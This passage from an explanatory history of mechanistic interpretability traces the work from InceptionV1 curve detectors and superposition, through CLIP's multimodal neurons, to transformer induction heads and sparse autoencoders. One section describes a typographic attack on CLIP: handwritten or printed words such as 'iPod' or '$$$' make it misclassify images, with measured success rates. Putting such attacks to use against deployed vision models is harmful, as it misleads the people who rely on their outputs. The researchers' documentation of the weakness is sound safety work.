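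The remaining 45% is the weakest part of the case. Cammarata and colleagues attributed it to labelling errors and noisy images. To support this, they worked out which neurons in the previous layer had caused each activation and made a feature visualization of that combination. These pictures often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. (After hundreds of images, Cammarata was seeing afterimages of curves and could not always tell whether a faint one was real.) But many neurons in the previous layer detect lines and curves themselves, so a picture built from them might look curved even if neuron 379 had responded to noise.

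Drawn curves gave clearer results. The best ones activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet images, and changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Together, the ten neurons cover most orientations, and other neurons that respond to curves at two angles help to fill the few gaps. The drawings also revealed a weakness, because changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

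The evidence that curves activate these neurons is very good. Ruling out a minor second function for the neurons is harder, and the team claimed only that any such function would have to be rare.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

The curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Filters here cover a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, so 25 weights connect each earlier neuron to each later one. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The weights along the curve are negative if the orientations are opposite.

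As a simplified example, suppose a neuron detects arches using an earlier detector, which has an activation of 1 wherever it finds a short piece of arch. The neuron's weights from that detector are +2 at five squares that form an arch and 0 elsewhere, and its bias is −6. A complete arch gives 5 × 2 − 6 = 4. Two stray pieces give 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the weights from an earlier detector of upside-down arches are −2 at the same squares, each piece of an upside-down arch there lowers the total by 2. The later neuron therefore responds only when short curves line up into a longer one.

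The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred angle, so understanding one of the ten explains much of the other nine. The team called this property equivariance. The 25 weights are a slight simplification, because the network first compresses the earlier layer into fewer channels, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring a ReLU in between.

If this reading is correct, one should be able to build curve detectors without copying the trained weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021). As Olah describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The layers detect lines, then simple curves, then full curves. The team tested both networks on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the handmade neurons responded approximately as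 the trained ones did.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that being able to write weights by hand is "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is higher than any standard in the earlier visual work, where researchers mostly looked at pictures and named neurons. The handmade version shows that the procedure the team read off the weights is enough to detect curves. But the handmade version was less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture, so the about 50,000 trained weights must also do things that the procedure omits.

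### Dogs facing left and right

The last step of the curve circuit spans two layers. *Zoom In* also describes a circuit for dogs' heads that spans four. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. In the fourth layer, some neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could instead have recognised heads by detecting fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement.

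Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. A much reduced version of the circuit is

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

head = left + right

A dog facing left, with l = 5 and r = 1, gives 4, and its mirror image also gives 4. A jumble of dog parts that supports both directions equally, with l = r = 5, gives 0. A neuron that added l and r would give the jumble 10 and the real dog 6. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The real circuit is less strict because other connections bypass the two pathways.

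The positions of the weights also fit this account. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the side where it should be. The team was somewhat surprised that training could produce this arrangement.

Explanations of this kind make testable predictions. According to Olah's tutorial, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Bolei Zhou's group had removed neurons in 2018 and found that accuracy fell on the classes related to them. Olah's test is more specific, because ImageNet has no class for "facing right" and the prediction came from the neuron's place in a circuit. However, it is a single demonstration, and removing other neurons might not give such clear results.

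### Cars in dog neurons

The neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels is in a later layer, mixed4c. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues showed this arrangement in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) by making a feature visualization for each position in the neuron's filter. The car neuron's strongest connections to the next layer lead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another car neuron.

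Olah and colleagues named this phenomenon superposition. They suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features that share neurons seldom appear together. For example, suppose that two neurons have activations x₁ and x₂. Pugs activate them at (10, 0), collies at (0, 10) and cars at (8, 8). The next layer can recover the cars with

car = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 12)

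which gives 4 for a car and 0 for either dog. It can recover the pugs with max(0, x₁ − x₂), which gives 10 for a pug and 0 for a car or a collie. Two neurons now represent three things. The price is that a photograph of a pug with a collie gives (10, 10), and the car detector responds with 8.

The saving grows with the size of the layer, because a layer with n neurons fits only n directions at right angles to each other, while the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

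Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem that had troubled the team since *Feature Visualization*. Neuron 55 in a layer called mixed4e, for example, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bodywork, so the team concluded that it responds to unrelated things rather than to something the images share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights. They called neurons like this polysemantic, a term linguists use for words with several meanings.

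Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron that detects only wheels excites a neuron that detects only cars, the meaning of the weight between them is obvious. If each neuron detects five things, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, such as cat to boat or wheel to cat. Some may be useful and others may be side effects of features sharing a neuron, and the weight alone does not show which are which.

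Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge to their approach. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with a single meaning per neuron, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. Later work on toy models and sparse autoencoders pursued the first idea.

The car circuit is suggestive evidence for superposition because the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others. If cars and dogs had been mixed from the start, the network might just have failed to separate them. But this was one example, and the reason for the mixing was a conjecture. In his tutorial, Olah left open how common polysemantic neurons are, why they form, and whether there are hidden features that nobody notices because each is only a small part of many neurons.

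### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The team's next large study was of CLIP, a newer network that OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP consists of an image network and a language network, trained together on pictures from the internet so that each picture matches its caption. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". InceptionV1 has a neuron for faces in photographs, but it hardly responds to drawings or text.

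The comparison came from neuroscience, where Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported in 2005 that some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. Goh and colleagues preferred not to call their own examples "concept neurons", in case readers took the label too literally. Each neuron also responds, more weakly, to things associated with its main subject, as the Donald Trump neuron does to Mike Pence.

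The researchers classified a random sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from about 64% to 88%. The researchers also judged the neurons themselves, and it is easy to find a label for a neuron that responds to a loose group of associated things.

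The most famous result was an attack that needs only a pen and paper. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested that written words might fool it. When the team stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They then measured how often the attack works on a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations. They printed a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7 or 8% of the pixels.

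| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Success | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | Looking at neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Looking at neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | Looking at neurons |

The attack works because of what the neurons respond to. For example, the neuron that supports "piggy bank" also responds to words about money, so printing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog raises the score for "piggy bank". This resembles the activation atlas result with the baseball and the grey whale. But the team also found good attacks without using any knowledge of neurons, just by trying short class names. Part of the problem is that the test allows only one answer, even though a photograph of an apple labelled "iPod" does contain that word. Giving the network more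 descriptive captions to choose from reduces the problem.

Examining neurons also revealed biases that nobody had tested for. One neuron responded both to words about terrorism and to words about Islam, and another linked immigration with Latin America.

Some of CLIP's abilities remained unexplained. It often identified San Francisco as the location of the team's own photographs, and sometimes identified the neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron, or a simple combination of neurons for ideas like "California" and "city", that explained this. They suspected that the model's activations encoded the information as a direction or some more complicated pattern.

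Goh and colleagues traced how neurons contribute to CLIP's answers, but they did not rebuild CLIP's features from the weights, which the team had done for curves. The study therefore mainly supports the first claim of *Zoom In*, that networks contain understandable features, and extends it to a far more capable network than InceptionV1.

### What was new and what was inherited

Voss and colleagues write that, to the best of the team's knowledge, nobody before them had translated the weights between hidden layers into meaningful algorithms. Researchers had often shown pictures of first-layer weights, which connect directly to red, green and blue pixels. Some had worked through the weights of toy networks by hand or published statistics about weights in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize how the field later described its own history, agree that the team's approach was new within computer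 vision.

Apart from that step, almost everything the team used, including feature visualization and tuning curves, came from earlier vision research and neuroscience. *Curve Detectors* points out that the figures Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013 already contain hints of neurons that detect curves. The idea of a motif, a pattern that recurs in many circuits, came from systems biology.

The new method also depended on the older ones, because the team had to name the neurons before it could interpret the connections between them.

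Reading the connections works best over one layer at a time. To see a neuron's effect two or more layers later, the team multiplied the weights together and ignored the nonlinear steps. This can give badly wrong results. In the equations for dog heads, removing the two ReLUs makes the total (l − r) + (r − l) = 0, so the evidence would seem to have no effect on the neuron. Voss and colleagues found this problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which combine opposite cases in the same way.

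Each neuron also has many small weights that nobody had time to examine. Voss and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much of the neuron's behavior these weights explain.

The main limitation was scale. The team expected the ten curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. Olah estimated in a tutorial that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well", and about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. They must have had much less evidence for most of these neurons than for the curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues thought that people can usually tell a neuron's main function at a glance from a feature visualization and a few photographs. They may be right, but the experiments with human participants described earlier are a reason for some caution about such quick judgments.

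Olah told the tutorial's audience that no human understood any non-trivial neural network. He challenged the field to fully understand just one, and asked how anyone would define success.

### Neuroscientists and the mouse brain

The team presented this work to several scientific communities before and during its publication. In 2019, Olah presented the ideas in *Zoom In* in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. He also presented them informally at two machine-learning institutes, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto, and at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The 2020 tutorial took place at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. Anyone could join the discussion on Distill's online chat. By Olah's count that year, some 300 people had signed up, about 20 took an active part and around ten researchers were working on circuits. Olah asked vision researchers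 and neuroscientists for criticism, whatever part safety played in his motives.

Neuroscientists contributed a great deal to the circuits work. Olah and colleagues thank them for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work". Brian Wandell's advice about tuning curves and families of neurons became central to *Curve Detectors*, which plots the tuning of all ten curve-detecting neurons together.

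Neuroscience also offered a possible test of universality, the claim the team had the least evidence for. They had seen similar curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But they called this evidence "anecdotal", because they had compared only a couple of simple features and had not checked whether the same weights produced them. Finding the same features in an animal's brain would be more impressive, especially if artificial networks had revealed them first.

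Curve detectors could not provide such a test, since neuroscientists had already found neurons in monkeys that prefer curves. A family of neurons that nobody on the team had expected was a better candidate. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the thread, reports fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. Olah and colleagues thought these neurons help find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background. Some neuroscientists told them that brains might contain something similar.

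In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (February 2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues reported neurons of this kind in mice. They recorded from large numbers of neurons in the primary visual cortex, built models that predict each neuron's responses, and used the models to generate varied images that should all activate the same neuron. They then checked the results in living mice. The method closely resembles feature visualization with a reward for variety. The images indicated that one part of a neuron's receptive field responds to a fine texture regardless of its exact position, while the other part responds to a coarse pattern in a fixed position.

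Ding and colleagues report that 76.5% of the neurons preferred finer detail in the first part than in the second. Simulations of the classical simple and complex cells showed no such preference. In a further test on the computer models, 99.1% of the neurons preferred images that contained an object's boundary to images of a single striped pattern, whereas most of the simulated cells preferred the single pattern. Andreas Tolias of Stanford, a senior member of the team, said in a University of Göttingen press release that differences in texture help to separate an object from its background. Olah and colleagues had suggested something very similar for InceptionV1.

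This is the best evidence for universality so far, and Olah and colleagues had said in advance that such a result would be extremely strong support. The mouse study was not entirely independent of their work. Its author list, as reproduced in Sollich's *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, includes Sophia Sanborn, whom *Zoom In* thanks for discussing its connections with neuroscience. This probably matters little, because the images were produced by a search program, not drawn to fit a theory. A more important limit is that the study supports universality for only one simple feature and provides no evidence about detectors for dogs or cars. It also does not show that the mouse neurons get their preferences from the same arrangement of connections as the neurons in InceptionV1.

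### Naming the field

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this kind of work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has confirmed more than once that he meant to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps.

The date of the first use is less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe place it in the Circuits thread, but the words they quote are "mechanistic implementations", from a note in *Zoom In* on what Olah began studying in 2018. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" does not occur in *Zoom In*. The earliest explicit definition they cite comes from a 2021 report on language models by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, which compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The phrase therefore probably entered public use between March 2020 and the end of 2021. Before that, researchers who studied language models had occasionally used "mechanisms" to mean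 a network's internal algorithms.

Olah's explanation of the term dates from 2024, but it fits the older documents reasonably well. *Zoom In* contrasts its approach with work that looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and Olah's tutorial says that reverse engineering "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". Neither singles out saliency maps as the approach it contrasts with.

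Circuits research and saliency methods overlapped in practice. To find out why an image activated a curve detector, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activations in the previous layer by their weights. This is the same calculation as gradient × input, one of the saliency methods that had failed critics' tests. It is more reliable between adjacent layers, where it produces a list of neurons with known functions instead of a map of pixels. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) used saliency scores to find circuits automatically, by removing connections from an image network while preserving a chosen feature's response.

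## From image circuits to transformer circuits, 2021 to 2024

The 2021 report that defined mechanistic interpretability by analogy with a compiled program was about language models. By then Olah had co-founded Anthropic, an AI safety company led by Dario Amodei. There he and a mostly new group of colleagues adapted the circuits approach to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. They still wanted to work out a network's algorithms from its weights, but many of their visual tools didn't work on text.

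### A new team and a stated safety motive

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give their reasons for reverse engineering transformers in the first two paragraphs of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Language models were coming into wide use, and their makers and users kept discovering new abilities and harmful behaviours, even years after a model was trained. Reverse engineering might explain such problems more systematically, and might even help people anticipate problems in powerful models not yet built. *Zoom In*, published less than two years earlier, had made no such argument in its main text.

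The report's statement of contributions helps explain the difference. Olah wrote the draft, and Amodei "contributed heavily to the high-level framing", so the opening may reflect Amodei's thinking as much as Olah's. A company founded around safety also had an obvious reason to describe its research this way. But Hubinger's 2019 account shows that Olah already held a version of the argument, so the new employer probably affected what he wrote in public more than what he believed.

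*Zoom In* had six authors, and only Olah is also among the 25 on the 2021 report, though Shan Carter, another of the six, had joined Anthropic by 2024. Goh, Cammarata and Chelsea Voss appear in the report's acknowledgements, alongside safety researchers such as Christiano and Hubinger. Anthropic also had a practical advantage. Anyone could download InceptionV1, but few groups outside the large companies could train and inspect big language models, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the systems for doing so.

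The team published on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and copied Distill's practice of printing comments and replications next to an article. *Transformer Circuits*, an announcement to AI safety researchers on the Alignment Forum, said the work applied circuits-style interpretability to language models. Later the team also began to post unfinished results, a practice close to the open-notebook science that Olah had hoped to try when he left Google. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

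### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current lists and adds the result to them. At the end, another matrix converts the last token's list into a score for each of some 50,000 possible next tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream:

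final list = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Each layer of InceptionV1 replaces the numbers from the layer before, but each layer of a transformer adds to them, so a researcher can ask how much each part of the network contributed to the score for a given word.

However, the residual stream has no obvious neurons. One could rotate all the lists, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions, so in theory no single number in a list should have a special meaning. (In 2023 Anthropic reported that some individual numbers in the stream do behave unusually, and tentatively attributed this to the training algorithm.) In image networks, by contrast, the ReLU gives individual neurons a special status, which is probably why Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet removed most of its concept detectors. Since the stream had no obvious neurons to study, the team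 concentrated on the weights that connect to it and paid less attention to the numbers in it.

### What an attention head reads and writes

Transformers have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain ordinary neurons. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, has 96 of each. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress with MLP neurons.

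An attention layer contains several heads that work independently. For the token at position i, a head first gives a score to every position j up to and including i:

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tokens' lists in the residual stream. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The head then adds the following to the list at position i:

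output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what it does with that information. Programmers normally store each as two smaller matrices, which is far more efficient. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each pair together because only the products affect what the head does.

In a model with one attention layer, the lists that a head receives are simply embeddings. One can therefore multiply in the embedding matrix W_E and the final matrix W_U as well:

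W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

W_U W_OV W_E

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token. An entry in the first table shows how strongly a head at the word "in" attends to an earlier "keep". An entry in the second shows how much attending to "keep" raises the score for "mind". Together, these entries help the model complete "keep that in" with "mind".

The circuits team had read InceptionV1's weights in much the same way, but first had to name the neurons those weights connect. Here the rows and columns are already words. Multiplying the weights is also more trustworthy here than it was across several layers of InceptionV1, where it ignored the ReLUs. Without MLP layers, and with the attention weights held fixed, the path from tokens to scores is linear, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues set aside.

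They also worked out what corresponds to a convolutional filter in a transformer. In InceptionV1, arranging the weights between two neurons by position makes their pattern visible. In a transformer, the weights can be arranged by attention head instead. A head that always attends to the previous token acts like one square of a filter, so a convolution is a special case of attention in which each head attends to a fixed relative position. Other heads choose by content and might, for example, attend to the previous verb.

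Most heads in the one-layer models copied earlier words. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a head that, at the word "Doctor", attends to an earlier surname such as "Smith" and raises the score for "Smith" as the next word. By the team's summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree.

The tables also let the researchers find the model's mistakes directly in its weights, without having to look for them in its output. If the same head helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head must therefore also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

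It is debatable whether anyone understands even a one-layer model, because each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to knowing what it means to query a large database without being able to hold all its contents in their heads. Their method showed what each weight means, but it did not solve the problem of scale that had slowed the work on InceptionV1.

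### An induction head on four words

Heads in a second attention layer can use the output of heads in the first. Olah discovered the most important example, a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence. Given the text "blue cat sat blue", the model should predict "cat".

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, and adds a record of that earlier token to the stream.
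2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, compares the current token with these records. At the second "blue", it gives a high score to any position whose record is "blue".
3. Its output-value matrix copies the token it finds there, which raises the score for that token.

If the matching position scores 4 and the other three positions each score 0, softmax gives the match a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95.

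| Position | Token | Record added by the first layer | Score from the second "blue" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | cat | follows "blue" | 4 | 95% |
| 3 | sat | follows "cat" | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | blue | follows "sat" | 0 | 2% |

A one-layer model cannot do this, because a head's score for a position depends only on the two tokens involved, and the word "cat" by itself does not show that "blue" came before it. Such a model can copy "cat" only where "cat" is generally a plausible next word.

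To test the explanation, the team repeated a sequence of random tokens three times. General knowledge of English does not help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Cammarata and colleagues had shown drawn curves to InceptionV1 for the same purpose, to remove everything from the input except the pattern in question. The weights were also consistent with the explanation, because in each induction head the matrix that matches tokens and the matrix that copies them both tended to map tokens onto themselves.

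The team later found a bug in its software and corrected one diagram. Two of the induction heads in the example model also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is more complicated than the minimal version above. The main connection was still to the head that attends to the previous token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that induction heads could mislead gradient-based attribution, the family of methods behind saliency maps. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, as here, small changes to the attention scores barely affect where it attends. Gradient-based attribution would therefore assign little importance to the first "blue", even though that word determines which token the head copies. Saliency maps have the same problem with the switched-off edge neuron.

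### Do these heads explain in-context learning?

Language models get better at predicting a text the more of it they have seen. They can also pick up a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most of it, in models of every size. They again gave safety as a reason for the work, arguing among other things that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate.

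"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) scored in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this score rose abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

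Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team intervened. They altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key (the list against which the head matches the current token) into that of the token it scores:

new keyⱼ = α keyⱼ + (1 − α) keyⱼ₋₁

Training sets α, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The change lets a single head match on the preceding word, which makes induction possible in one layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. The team also removed heads one at a time in small models. In the small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

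Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, which covered 34 models and more than 50,000 removals of heads:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

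The grade for the last cell seems generous, because the team had not removed heads from its largest models and the score favours the hypothesis. Names and phrases recur in most long texts, so a model that copies them will do better at the 500th token whether or not it can learn a new task from examples. The best evidence on this point comes from a few heads in a 40-layer model. They copy random sequences, as the definition requires, but one of them also attends to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another matches abstract patterns, so that "January bird" leads it to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". On problems like this it placed about 65% of its attention correctly. These examples make the broad claim plausible, but they don't show that such heads account for most in-context learning.

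Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues say in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that the evidence that induction heads exist is robust, but they call the timing of the heads' formation an "interesting coincidence".

For large models, then, the team had partly given up reading weights. Olsson and colleagues compare their approach to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop, studies injuries and interferes with animals' brains. One of their analyses compares models by their predictions on a fixed set of tokens. They credit its core idea to earlier work by Erhan, whose Montreal group had introduced activation maximization. Activation maximization plays no part in the argument. Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, which works for the brightness of a pixel but does not naturally produce readable text, because words are discrete. The team instead looked at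 passages that activate a head or neuron, much as its predecessors had looked at photographs.

### Five features in two dimensions

Besides attention heads, transformers have MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. Elhage and colleagues could interpret few of the neurons in these layers, apart from some near the start of the model that respond to groups of similar phrases. They suspected the cause was superposition, which the circuits team had first noticed when it found that InceptionV1's dog neurons also represented cars.

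Anthropic tried both of the remedies suggested in *Zoom In*. In June 2022 it reported that a different activation function made more of a language model's neurons understandable. The other remedy, unfolding a trained network into a larger one with a neuron for each feature, required a better understanding of how superposition works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. One of the main contributors was Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who had helped develop TCAV at Google.

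Their model squeezes a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

summed over all features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The data are artificial. Each feature is absent, with value 0, with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1.

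The assumption that features are usually absent comes from vision research. Most positions in a photograph, for example, contain no curve or dog's head. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to classical work on natural images, citing a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

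Some made-up round numbers show how the pentagon works. Let the five directions lie 72 degrees apart, each with length 1.2, and let every bias be −0.45. If one feature is present with value 1, then the output for a feature at angle θ from it is

x′ = max(0, 1.44 cos θ − 0.45)

The feature at 0 degrees has an output of 0.99. Its two neighbours, at 72 degrees, each get 1.44 × 0.31 − 0.45, or almost exactly zero. The two features at 144 degrees get negative totals, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore recovers the right feature out of five from two numbers.

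Errors occur when features coincide. If features 1 and 3 are both present, they interfere so much that both their outputs are zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets 0.44. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of cases, but if each is present half the time, this happens in 81% of cases and superposition no longer helps. The ReLU is also needed to remove the small overlaps from the output, and a purely linear version of the model never stores more features than it has dimensions.

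The team also put a ReLU on the hidden list h, which turns its numbers into neurons. When features were common, each stored feature had its own neuron. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features each, and one network could contain both kinds of neuron. This fits what the circuits team had seen in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues say that the alignment of some features with single neurons justified much of the original circuits work.

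*Toy Models of Superposition* proves that networks can store features this way and gives conditions under which they do. It provides much less evidence that large models do so. The researchers designed data with more features than neurons, and with features that rarely occur together, because they believed real data was like that. They admit that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspect that the neat polygons are partly a product of the toy setup.

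### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

If a network does store its features in superposition, one might recover them by looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this. It receives a list of activations x from the network under study and computes a strength for each feature in a much larger set:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

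x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the lists eᵢ, dᵢ and b and the numbers cᵢ to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which favours explanations that use few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The two neurons that responded to pugs, collies and cars in the discussion of InceptionV1 show why this can work. Pugs activated them at (10, 0), collies at (0, 10) and cars at (8, 8). Suppose the autoencoder has three directions of length 1, one for pugs, one for collies and one for cars, halfway between the other two. It could rebuild (8, 8) from 8 units of pug and 8 of collie, at a penalty of 16λ, or from 11.3 units of car, at a penalty of 11.3λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so using the car direction gives the lower total loss.

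The same preference can lead to mistakes. A photograph of a pug and a collie gives (10, 10), and the loss is also lower when the autoencoder rebuilds this as a car. Both the method and superposition itself depend on such coincidences being rare. Since the loss rewards sparse reconstruction, a sparse autoencoder may also learn features that the network doesn't use.

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of an idea from vision science becoming central to the interpretability of language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed an explanation of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. They represented each small patch of a natural photograph as a sum of basic patterns, and looked for a set of patterns that could reproduce the patches accurately while using only a few at a time. Their objective had the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's loss, an error and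 a penalty on activity. The patterns that emerged were short edges at particular places and angles, much like the stimuli that simple cells in the cortex respond to most strongly. Their 1997 paper extended this to sets with more patterns than a patch has pixels, just as a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than its input has dimensions.

The main differences are that sparse coding starts from pixels rather than a network's activations, and that it searches for the best strengths for every patch, while an autoencoder computes them in one step. Olshausen and Field were trying to understand how brains see, not working on AI safety. Olshausen also helped bring the idea to transformers. In 2021 he worked with Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun to analyse a transformer's internal representations using a related technique, dictionary learning, two years before sparse autoencoders became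 popular.

Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors published a study of them in language models and Anthropic used one to extract a large number of understandable features from a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and reported that some of the features seemed relevant to safety. The team could now look for circuits among features again, as it had in InceptionV1, but using directions found by an autoencoder rather than neurons.

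### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 was a good network for testing the new method because people already knew a great deal about it. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as inputs. Gorton worked at Cellware Labs, a small San Francisco company, and discussed the project with Olah.

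Cammarata and colleagues had studied ten curve-detecting neurons, which didn't cover every orientation. Gorton repeated their test with drawn curves of many angles and radii. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. The network spread each of these missing detectors over several neurons, so no single neuron had revealed them.

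The autoencoders also split up neurons that had puzzled the circuits team. Neuron 359 in the layer mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles, separated mainly into a detector for each angle and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, which is consistent with that explanation. Another neuron, which the team had been unable to classify, separated into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and other simple patterns.

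Gorton offers these as examples and does not claim to have shown a general trend. The new curve detectors also may not be features that the network uses. A curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons will weakly activate both, so a direction that combines the two neurons will respond best to curves in between, whether or not the rest of the network treats that direction as a feature. Gorton's evidence comes from photographs, drawings and optimised images, but not from the weights, which were an important part of the case for the original ten. The case would be much stronger if somebody showed that later layers rely on the new detectors.

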